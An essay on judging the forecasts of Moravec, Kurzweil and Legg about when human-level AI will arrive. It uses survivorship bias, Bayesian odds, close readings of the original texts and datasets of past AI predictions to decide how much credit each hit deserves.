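# How much credit a forecaster deserves when an AI prediction appears to come true

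## Why a correct prediction can mislead

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the cognitive work people do. As of December 2026, nobody has established when it arrived or will arrive, but people have been predicting a date since the 1950s. Three of these forecasters now get a good deal of praise. In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began estimating how much computing power it would take to match a human brain and when researchers could afford it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, formed his view around 2001 and has long put the date in the second half of the 2020s.

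All three made hardware-based forecasts, which date human-level AI by when computers will reach some level of power, often an estimate of the brain's. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he worked from a graph of how much computation a given sum of money buys. The graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the amount of computation multiplies by the same factor in every equal period.

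These dates once looked eccentric but no longer do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he was saying five to ten years, and he still counts memory and continuous learning among the unsolved problems. Yet Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, asked Kurzweil "why did you get it right and they didn't?", crediting him with a correct prediction before 2029 had arrived.

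Kurzweil may deserve this praise, but somebody would be getting it even if no forecaster had ever known anything. Sixty people who know nothing about AI could each name a different year from 1971 to 2030 (the numbers are illustrative). If human-level AI arrives in 2028, one of them will be exactly right and four more will be within two years. If it had arrived in 1990, five others would have come just as close, and people would now be quoting them.

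Kurzweil's own account leaves out forecasters who named much earlier dates than he did. He recalls a Stanford conference where the average estimate was a hundred years and nobody else said thirty. The description of his session in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) also compares him only with people who named later dates. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts and found that the mathematician I. J. Good had guessed 1978, and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If Good's guess had been correct, interviewers would have asked him how he knew.

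### The stock-tip letters

An old swindle shows how this can happen. A man who knows nothing about shares writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a certain share will go up that week and the other half that it will go down. Whichever way the share moves, 512 people have seen him make a correct prediction. He drops the rest, splits the 512 in the same way the next week, and repeats this every week. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has seen him get ten out of ten predictions right. He then offers to sell her an eleventh, which is no more reliable than a coin toss.

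Ransom (2021) describes the scheme in *Scams and Cons* and notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it the touting pyramid. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg tells it as the tale of the Baltimore stockbroker. A commenter in the forum thread *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?* (2012) traced it further back, to a 1957 episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* in which the letters also covered elections and sporting events.

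The last recipient can do the arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten two-way calls in a row right for her. But he was certain to get ten right for somebody, because he divided his predictions among 1,024 people so that one of them would receive only correct calls. She can't tell that he did this because she can't see the other 1,023 people.

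Statisticians call this survivorship. The failures drop out of view, and the observer judges by what remains. It is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the result influences which cases we see. This can happen without anyone cheating. The science writer Martin Gardner imagined a hundred psychologists who each test a volunteer for telepathy. Most get nothing and quietly give up. By luck, one volunteer scores high session after session, and the psychologist, unaware of the other ninety-nine, writes an enthusiastic paper.

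AI forecasters are much more like Gardner's psychologists than like the swindler. They chose their own dates and mostly believed them, and readers did the selecting by forgetting whoever was wrong. Readers may forget even a forecaster who is on course to be right. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, also took the cost of hardware into account in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and arrived at a range of roughly 2022 to 2076. That range may well contain the right year, yet he is mentioned far less often than Kurzweil, perhaps because a single year is easier to remember than a range of half a century.

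The swindler's letters differ from AI forecasts in two ways. The swindler covers every outcome exactly once, whereas AI forecasters read one another and their predictions cluster, so some years get many forecasts and others almost none. He also has no reasons for his tips, whereas Moravec had a chart to support his forecast. The letters therefore show only that a record can look perfect without skill. Judging whether that happened with these particular records requires comparing how likely such a hit was with skill and without it.

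### Luck, skill and odds

Skill here means a tendency to be right more often than chance because of knowledge or method. Luck is being right without skill. A forecast is a hit when its date falls within a stated window around the actual date, or around the date now expected. The pool is all the comparable forecasts that people made, including the failed and forgotten ones. We can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to work out how much a hit should raise our confidence that the forecaster's skill produced it. The rule is easiest to follow with odds.

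Odds are a probability written as a comparison. If it rains on one night in five, the odds of rain on a given night are 1 to 4. Suppose someone gets up in the morning and finds the lawn wet. Rain always wets the lawn; dew or a neighbour's sprinkler wets it on one dry night in four. (All of these figures are illustrative.) A wet lawn is therefore four times as probable after a rainy night as after a dry one. That factor of four is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply by it:

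odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds that it rained rise from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a 50% chance. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 nights, 20 are rainy and 80 are dry. The lawn is wet after all 20 rainy nights and after 20 of the dry ones, so rain accounts for 20 of the 40 wet mornings.

If the sprinkler instead runs every night, the lawn is wet each morning whether or not it rained, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the odds of rain stay at 1 to 4. Wet grass is then no longer evidence of rain, even though rain still wets the grass just as reliably.

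We start with the prior, the probability that a forecaster has skill before we count the hit. We then update it by the likelihood ratio, which is the skilled hit rate (how probable a hit is for someone with skill) divided by the chance hit rate (how probable it is for someone without). People who are impressed by a hit tend to think only about the skilled hit rate. The chance hit rate matters just as much, and we have to estimate it from the whole pool of forecasters rather than only the one who was right.

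Suppose, again for illustration, that one letter sender in a million can really call the market ten weeks in a row and the rest are running the swindle. A real expert would certainly have sent the woman ten correct tips, and a swindler would have done so only once in 1,024 times, so her evidence is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 1,024. It raises the odds that her sender is an expert from about 1 to a million to about 1 to 977. She should keep her money, because such skill is so rare (the prior is so low) that the sender is still far more likely to be a swindler.

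Her neighbour, who hears about the case only because somebody got ten out of ten, learns nothing from it about whether the sender is an expert or a fraud. Every round of the swindle produces such a person, so the neighbour would have heard about one either way. The neighbour's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same. The two should draw different conclusions from the same ten correct calls because they learned of them in different ways. A reader who chose Kurzweil in 1999 and has followed him ever since is in a similar position to the recipient, while one who first heard of him because his prediction for 2029 had begun to look plausible is more like the neighbour.

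### Person, method and date

People who say that Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg "was right" can mean different things. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in his endorsement of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, calls Kurzweil the "greatest oracle of our digital age", which credits the person and implies that we should listen to him about other things too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credited a date when he read out Legg's 2011 forecast in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* and asked how Legg had arrived at "that accurate of an estimate" so early.

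The pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen credits a forecasting method. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalls reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding their argument close to magical thinking. He thought good algorithms needed deep insight, and he did not see how buying a roomful of computers would produce them. He then watched neural networks improve year after year as researchers trained them on more data with more hardware. He treated GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as the crucial test, because a much larger version of GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scale did not matter. It impressed him enough to conclude that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right!" Branwen thought he had checked a claim about what drives progress, though nobody in 2020 could have checked a forecast for 2029.

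A sound method can still produce poor dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble brain-level computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying about twenty, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on both levels of funding, and he predicted instead that a $10,000 computer would have that power in 2020 or 2030. He compared brains with the falling price of computing throughout, but he changed his estimate of the brain's computing power and his guess about how much anyone would spend. Anyone who credits the method for the last of these dates also has to count the first against it, or explain which inputs improved.

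The reverse also happens, and more cheaply: a person can name the right year for a bad reason, or for none.

When three forecasters with similar dates share one argument, they tend to be right or wrong together, so their correct predictions support that argument much less than three independent ones would. Legg, for example, told Patel that he formed his beliefs after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which gave him the idea that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He added that this growth would make algorithms that could exploit it increasingly valuable, so people would find them. Later research on AI timelines also builds on Kurzweil and Moravec, as the grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes.

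How we can use the credit also depends on whether the forecaster, the method or the date earned it. A date that has proved right is of no further use. If the forecaster has skill, we have a reason to ask for his next forecast, and if the method works, anyone can run it again with current figures.

### One trial, decades long

A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns the result the next morning, so after a year and 365 results, luck has mostly averaged out. Some AI forecasters now work under conditions a little like this, and those who learn within a year how far off they were can correct themselves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the predictions of several groups, and his own, against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly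 expected too much, and not by a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded the first year of their own published scenario and found that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to around 75%.

When a forecast names a date decades away, forecasters have little chance to acquire skill by practice, and the rest of us have little chance to detect it. Kurzweil's forecast named a date 30 years ahead. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died 55 years later, in 2016. In 1970 Good moved his guess from 1978 to about 1994, give or take ten years, before the first date had arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* argued on theoretical grounds that forecasts of this kind should be poor, and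 found in a database of 95 of them that the experts contradict one another.

Each long-range forecaster gets, in effect, one trial, and a careful one gives a probability instead of a firm prediction. Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and that he fully expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, to which he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." That defence is fair, but a 50% forecast also limits the praise he deserves if human-level AI arrives by then. If an imaginary rival had given it a 10% chance, its arrival by 2028 would raise the odds that Legg had the better forecast by a factor of five. If it did not arrive by then, those odds would fall by a little under half.

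## Establishing what was predicted and whether it has happened

Before anyone can score a forecast, they have to establish what it was. This is hard with Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil because all three have written or spoken about human-level AI many times over several decades, in words that don't quite match. A reader who wants to praise or blame them can usually find a sentence that helps. Moravec is the clearest example, because careful readers of the same book of his have come away with dates about twenty years apart.

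### One sentence from 1988

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) estimated that a computer would need ten teraops, or ten trillion operations per second, to match the human brain. He wrote that if computers kept improving at their past rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have this much power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030.

Moravec predicted how much a machine that matches the brain would cost in a given year, not when human-level AI would arrive. His price falls from $10 million in about 2010 to $1,000 in about 2030. That is a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, so he was assuming that the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every five years. At that rate, the machine would cost $1 million by about 2015, $100,000 by 2020 and $10,000 by 2025. To get a date for human-level AI from these prices, a reader has to add assumptions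 about how much researchers will spend on one computer and how long they will need to program it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, assumed the largest budget and no delay. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) contains an imaginary conversation, set in 1988, in which Moravec presents his new book and predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual modern name for what the character calls strong AI.) The character says he may be off by an order of magnitude here or there, but that even two such errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. On the real Moravec's price line, they would shift it by ten. Either way, a reader in 2021 would conclude that Moravec had failed.

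Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, traced the 2010 date to the sentence about prices and told Yudkowsky that he had most likely misread that sentence. From the surrounding text, Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. A commenter called jacob_cannell complained that Yudkowsky had made a straw man of Moravec, and pointed to a section of the book titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, skimmed the book and found Moravec predicting human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. He found no earlier or more precise prediction. Elsewhere on LessWrong, the forum that hosts this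 debate, one admirer calls Moravec a "true prophet" for having said 2028.

The evidence for the later reading is good, and much of it dates from 1988. In addition to the heading, the publisher's description of *Mind Children* has Moravec expecting human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the book's opening words, "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038, which is consistent with the earlier date because robots have to exist for a while before they are common. Moravec later recalled that by the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer had come to seem unlikely to him.

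Moravec also had a reason for ignoring the expensive machines. In his 1998 paper on computer hardware, he questioned why anyone would devote a scarce twenty-million-dollar asset to building a single artificial human when real ones were plentiful and cheap. He thought physicists and other scientists would reserve supercomputers for simulations that nothing else could run. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the brain. If he already held that view in 1988, he meant the supercomputer of 2010 as a milestone toward humanlike machines and was not predicting that it would think.

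Yudkowsky replied that Moravec wrote the 1998 paper ten years after the book, and may have been repairing a wrong argument after watching his earlier prediction grow less likely. This is a fair general worry, since authors do revise their arguments after the fact, and the remark about the twenty-million-dollar asset does come from the paper. But the forty-year heading and the fifty-year opening are both in the 1988 book, so Moravec could not have added them with hindsight.

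Yudkowsky's reading still has some support. Moravec held that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and on that view it would be strange if the first computers with the power of a brain produced nothing like a mind for twenty years. He had also made this kind of forecast in the 1970s, first for ten years ahead and then for twenty. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that the ten-year forecast depended on a crash programme, and that his later twenty-year updates were for human competence in multimillion-dollar computers.

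Moravec's 1980 supercomputer forecast was for about 2000, and it failed. Yudkowsky attributed a forecast of 2010 to the Moravec of 1988, but Moravec had given up on the supercomputer idea by then, so 2010 is a misreading of *Mind Children*.

The sentence does predict hardware, and people can already check that. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* grants in a footnote that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer, which Yudkowsky dates to 2008. An even earlier example is from 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. The cheap machine also came early. Sony rates its PlayStation 5, which went on sale for $499 in 2020, at slightly over ten trillion operations per second, though that rating counts simple arithmetic on a graphics chip, which is not quite the general-purpose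 computing Moravec had in mind. Anyone scoring Moravec on computing power can already give him credit, but it is too early to score him on human-level AI.

### What Moravec said ten years later

In the 1990s Moravec revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. He had originally worked out what the retina computes and scaled up by the number of neurons. He now scaled up by volume, because most brain neurons are much larger than retinal ones, and his estimate rose from ten trillion operations per second to a hundred trillion. Computers had meanwhile improved faster than he expected, which made up for part of the difference.

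The dates Moravec gave then vary. In the 1998 paper, he predicted computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, while a chart caption describes humanlike robots as possible "before the middle of the next century". In the preface from May of the same year, he projected that thousand-dollar computers would have humanlike competence in forty years, which is 2038. In the description of his book *Robot* (1999), machines attain human intelligence by 2040 and surpass us by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that by 2040 we would have "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being", but according to the subtitle, robot brains will start to rival ours by 2050.

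Much of the scatter disappears once we separate Moravec's hardware forecast from his robot forecast. He expected universal robots to go through four generations of about a decade each, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Sufficiently powerful hardware would be affordable in the 2020s, and a robot that reasoned like a person would follow around 2040. Gwern Branwen read the 1998 paper in much the same way in his comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He took cheap hardware to be a prerequisite for the research to begin properly, and noted that Moravec didn't commit to how long the research would take. He also pointed out that only the most aggressive of Moravec's trend lines has the hardware arriving as early as 2020 or 2021.

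Moravec shouldn't be credited with predicting human-level AI for the 2020s on the basis of the 1998 paper, because he dated only the computer to that decade. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, his 1988 prediction will have been exactly right, and his 1998 prediction, made with ten more years of evidence, will have been ten or twelve years too late. He half expected such an error, since in the preface he called his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run" and promised a corrected projection in a future book, perhaps dated 2008.

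Moravec's target was also more demanding than the one most people have in mind today. He built robots, and by human equivalence he meant a machine that could get around in the world. In a passage Kokotajlo copied from the 1988 book, Moravec describes a robot fifty years in the future that reasons far better than a person and perceives and moves about as well as we do. A program that could do any desk job but couldn't clear a table would not meet that target. A scorer who counted such a program in 2028 as a hit would have to treat the body as optional, which Moravec never said it was.

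### Did Legg's target move?

Legg is easier to score in one respect, because he gave probabilities. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, by the sceptical blogger Al Fin, reports that in 2009 Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and gave a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 Legg said he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

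A log-normal curve climbs fairly steeply and then trails off slowly to the right. Its mode is the single most likely year. Its mean is the average, which the late years in the tail pull upwards. The date we want is the median, the year by which Legg thought human-level AI was as likely as not, and he didn't state it. On a log-normal curve the median always sits two thirds of the way from the mode to the mean, measured on a logarithmic scale. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode was 13 years away and the mean 16, so:

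median = 13^(1/3) × 16^(2/3) ≈ 14.9 years

This comes out close to 2027. The 2011 forecast therefore gave roughly even odds that human-level AI would exist by now, a little earlier than the 2028 date people usually quote for the 50% mark.

Legg's late dates are less consistent. His 2011 curve puts 90% of the probability before about 2036. In an interview around the same time, again assuming no disaster intervened, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If it arrives in 2040, a critic can say that on his curve Legg gave only about a 5% chance to a date that late. A defender can reply that in the interview he left a 10% chance for dates after 2050, and therefore more than 10% for dates after 2040.

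In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for what he called minimal AGI. As The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories.

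Before 2012 Legg had not made this distinction. He spoke of human-level AI and admitted that "human level" was a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. His central date has barely moved in over fourteen years if he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but it has moved from about 2027 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034 if he meant full AGI. The first reading seems more natural, because people who talk about human-level ability rarely mean the ability to compose symphonies. But Legg's wording allows both, and nobody made him choose at the time. Even the later dates would fall inside the eighteen-year interval he gave in 2009.

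According to The Decoder, Legg has at least said how he would check whether the goal has been reached. A system should first pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings should then search for weak points for months and find none. This test is demanding, and because the search is so long, a system that appeared in late 2028 could not pass until 2029.

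### Kurzweil's bet

The terms of Kurzweil's forecast are set out in a formal bet. In 2002, he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, hosts the bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

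In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing left many details open, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

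These terms matter because researchers have already reported a pass on easier ones. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a language model side by side. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Turing himself mentioned five minutes, so it is reasonable to say that a machine has passed a Turing test. But this result doesn't win Kurzweil his bet, because two hours gives a suspicious judge far more time to probe and to return to something the candidate said an hour earlier.

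A win for Kurzweil also wouldn't settle whether human-level AI had arrived, because many people don't share his view that the test measures human-level intelligence. A program might converse convincingly for two hours and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. The test might also fail a program more capable than any person because it answered too quickly or knew too much, unless it hid those abilities. Anyone grading his forecast therefore has to choose between grading the bet and grading the broader claim, and should choose before 2029.

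### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Human-level AI has existed for years by the most generous definitions. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the time were already general intelligences, despite their flaws, because they could attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Hassabis evidently disagrees, since he still puts its arrival in the future. Legg evidently disagreed too in December 2025, when he gave even odds on minimal AGI arriving by 2028.

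People who think general AI is still to come disagree about when it will arrive. In February 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He added that later dates come mostly from people who expect the present approach to AI to prove fruitless. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system and another about a fully general one, whose requirements include assembling a model car from instructions. Its forecasters have long expected the fully general system to arrive several years after the weakly general one.

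Whether a forecast counts as a hit can depend on how we define human-level AI. Suppose a hit is a forecast that falls within three years of the arrival date. (The window and the arrival dates here are illustrative.) If we accept the generous definition and say that human-level AI arrived in 2023, Legg's 2025 is a hit, while Moravec's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 are misses because they were too late. If it arrives in 2028, all three are hits. If we insist on a capable robot and the first one appears in 2037, Legg and Kurzweil miss, but Moravec has a hit with the dates he gave in 1998 and 1999. Having several dates makes a hit more likely, so a fair assessment has to give him less credit for it.

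### Marking a forecast

Most of these disputes would shrink if scorers did four things in order.

1. Copy out the forecaster's own words, with the year. Even the author's memory won't do as a substitute. In 1998 and again in 2004, Moravec recalled that his 1988 date was for a $10,000 computer. The sentence that Christiano quoted from the book has $1,000, and on Moravec's own price line that difference is worth five years.
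2. List every date the forecaster gave, including the ones he later dropped, and write beside each date what was supposed to arrive. Computing power, a mind and a robot need separate lines.
3. Fix the definition and the window before looking at what happened. This includes deciding what "by 2030" means. If it is a deadline, a $499 console in 2020 meets it comfortably. If it is an estimate of the year, Moravec was ten years out.
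4. Mark each line as a hit, a miss or open. A forecast stays open until its window closes or the thing arrives, however promising it looks.

The table applies this to the main forecasts, with "by" and "before" read as deadlines. It uses the stricter definitions, so Moravec's forecast requires the AI to have a body, Legg's is judged by his test, and Kurzweil's is judged by the terms of the bet.

| Forecast | What would arrive | When | Late 2026 |
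|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence, given a crash programme | About 1988 | Miss |
| Moravec, about 1980 | Human competence in multimillion-dollar computers | About 2000 | Miss |
| Moravec, 1988 | Ten trillion operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Hit |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same power for $1,000 | By 2030 | Hit |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence | 2028 | Open |
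| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike competence in $1,000 computers | 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellect | By 2040 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Open |
| Legg, 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer that passes the Turing test on the bet's terms | By the end of 2029 | Open |

The top row is debatable. Moravec made his 1978 date conditional on a crash programme that nobody funded, so a lenient scorer might exclude it instead of counting it as a miss. That scorer would also have to hold him to the conditions on his other forecasts. In 1988 he expected human equivalence to come in a cheap personal computer. If it arrives in 2028 in a data centre that cost billions of dollars, he will have predicted the year correctly but not the kind of machine.

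## Reconstructing the pool of forecasts

To estimate the chance hit rate, we need to know what every forecaster besides Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predicted, including those nobody quotes any more.

Forecasts should be chosen for the pool without regard to how they turned out. "Famous forecasts" is a bad rule, because forecasts become famous by coming true or by failing ridiculously. "Every published date we can find" is better, though it still depends on where the collectors look. Each forecaster should also count roughly once, or the people who give the most interviews will dominate the pool. For example, a scorer could count I. J. Good's forecasts as one failure or four. Besides his guesses of 1978 and 1994, Muehlhauser found one from 1959, of twenty years multiplied or divided by one and a half (somewhere between 1972 and 1989), and one from 1965, which gave a better than even chance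 of success before 2000.

Deciding how broad the pool should be is harder. A pool of hardware-based forecasts compares Kurzweil with people who reasoned as he did, but it has only about fifteen members, and some of the forecasters had read one another's work. A pool of everyone who ever gave a date is larger, but it mixes Moravec's price charts with journalists' hunches. It makes sense to look at both.

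### Ninety-five dates

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, the oldest from the 1950s. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in 2012.

Armstrong turned each forecast into a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. When a forecaster attached a 50% chance to a year, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's year. Some forecasters gave a date only for machines slightly below human level, or only for machines far above it. Armstrong kept those dates unchanged because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

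He had to judge from context whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a deadline or a range that starts tomorrow. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts of AI, shows how much this choice can matter with the example of two people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them fifty years apart.

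In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the spreadsheet and invited readers to work out their own dates, advising them to settle their criteria first. He also disclosed that the data included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed by the time he analysed the data.

Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the lag, the number of years between the making of a forecast and the date it names. People in the field joke that AI is always twenty years away, and the lags partly support this. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 had a lag of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to everyone else. In total, 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, fell within this ten-year band. Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, and the graph of their lags looked much like the graph for the rest.

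Predicting that AI will arrive in about twenty years is convenient for a forecaster, because the date is close enough to make his work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove him wrong during his career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A commenter on the forum post *AI timeline predictions* ran a cruder test, assuming that everybody lives to 80, and found that 31 of 65 forecasts placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 placed it later.

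### The expert column

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. As Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), the public spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It does have a column for how each forecaster arrived at the date, and "expert authority" is one of its eight possible entries. That label appears on 62 forecasts, the same number as the supposed experts. Sotala agreed that the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

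The "expert" label seems to mean that a forecast relied on expert intuition and gave no further argument. An AI researcher who explained his reasoning therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appear in both groups because each gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Given this overlap, it is not very surprising that the two groups had similar dates. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, so the label has some connection with expertise, but she did not think the connection was close enough to support the conclusion.

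The mistake doesn't affect the figures for the lag, because they don't depend on who was an expert. It is better to quote them as 34 of 95 forecasts than as 21 of 62 experts. Grace also noticed an unintended result of the mistake, which was that forecasts with a stated argument had much the same dates as forecasts without one. She read little into this, remarking that whether Kurzweil mentions hardware on a given occasion doesn't change his date much.

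Armstrong then redid the graph, sorting people by what they worked on and counting forecasts with lags of 10 to 25 years. These made up 54% of the forecasts by AGI researchers (people who work specifically on general AI), 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the remainder. The overall share was 36%, the same as before, but the band was now fifteen years wide instead of ten, so the habit of saying "about twenty years" looks weaker than it did in 2012.

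Forecasts still cluster inside the band, though. Another 22% looked more than 75 years ahead, which leaves 42% spread over the remaining sixty years of lags. Forecasters were more than three times as likely to choose any given year inside the band as any given year in those sixty. The groups are tiny, however. The 54% for AGI researchers is seven people out of 13.

### How ordinary was 2030?

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the data, ending up with 65 forecasts. It removed duplicates, forecasts that were not really about general AI, and a few whole surveys that had each been counted as one prediction. It also removed repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed.

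AI Impacts also coded the statements itself, recording two years for each: the latest in which the forecaster implied that human-level AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest in which they implied it was more likely than not. The medians are 2033 and 2037, respectively. With Armstrong's coding, the median is 2030, both before and after the cleaning. The averages are much later but mean little, because a few people named very distant dates.

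Half of the forecasters who committed to a year by which AI would probably exist chose 2037 or earlier. They may have expected it even sooner than these dates suggest. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI by 2020 whether it will exist by 2060, they will say yes, and AI Impacts then has to record 2060.

The futurists' dates are the most relevant to Kurzweil. The median was 2031 for the eight who made forecasts before 2000 and 2030 for the six who made them later. With so few people, neither median is very reliable, but Kurzweil's 2029 was close to both. He may well have been alone at his Stanford conference, but he would have sounded much less unusual among futurists. For forecasts made from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

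The median could be 2030 even if nobody predicted 2030, since half of the forecasters could have said 2000 and the other half 2060. AI Impacts doesn't report how many dates fall within five years of 2030, so it helps to check the hardware-based forecasts individually.

### The hardware-based forecasts

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gathers forecasts that came with both a date and substantial reasoning, and many of them extrapolate computing power. Some of the forecasters are well known, such as the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Richard Sutton. The list also includes forecasts by the journalist Kevin Drum and by Dani Eder, who posted his to an internet newsgroup.

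One of the less famous forecasts appears in Moravec's 1978 essay. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch about once a millisecond, which gave it roughly a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated that $1,000 would already buy a machine not much weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. To match the brain for the same money he needed a million machines, so prices had to fall by a factor of a thousand.

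By Moravec's own figures, the price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take fifteen years. He predicted it would take ten, with prices falling a hundredfold in the first five years, as cheap processors found a mass market, and tenfold in the next five. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, he will have been about forty years early, and this guess will account for only five of those years. Most of the error must come from his estimate of the brain or his view of what it would take to turn computing power into a mind.

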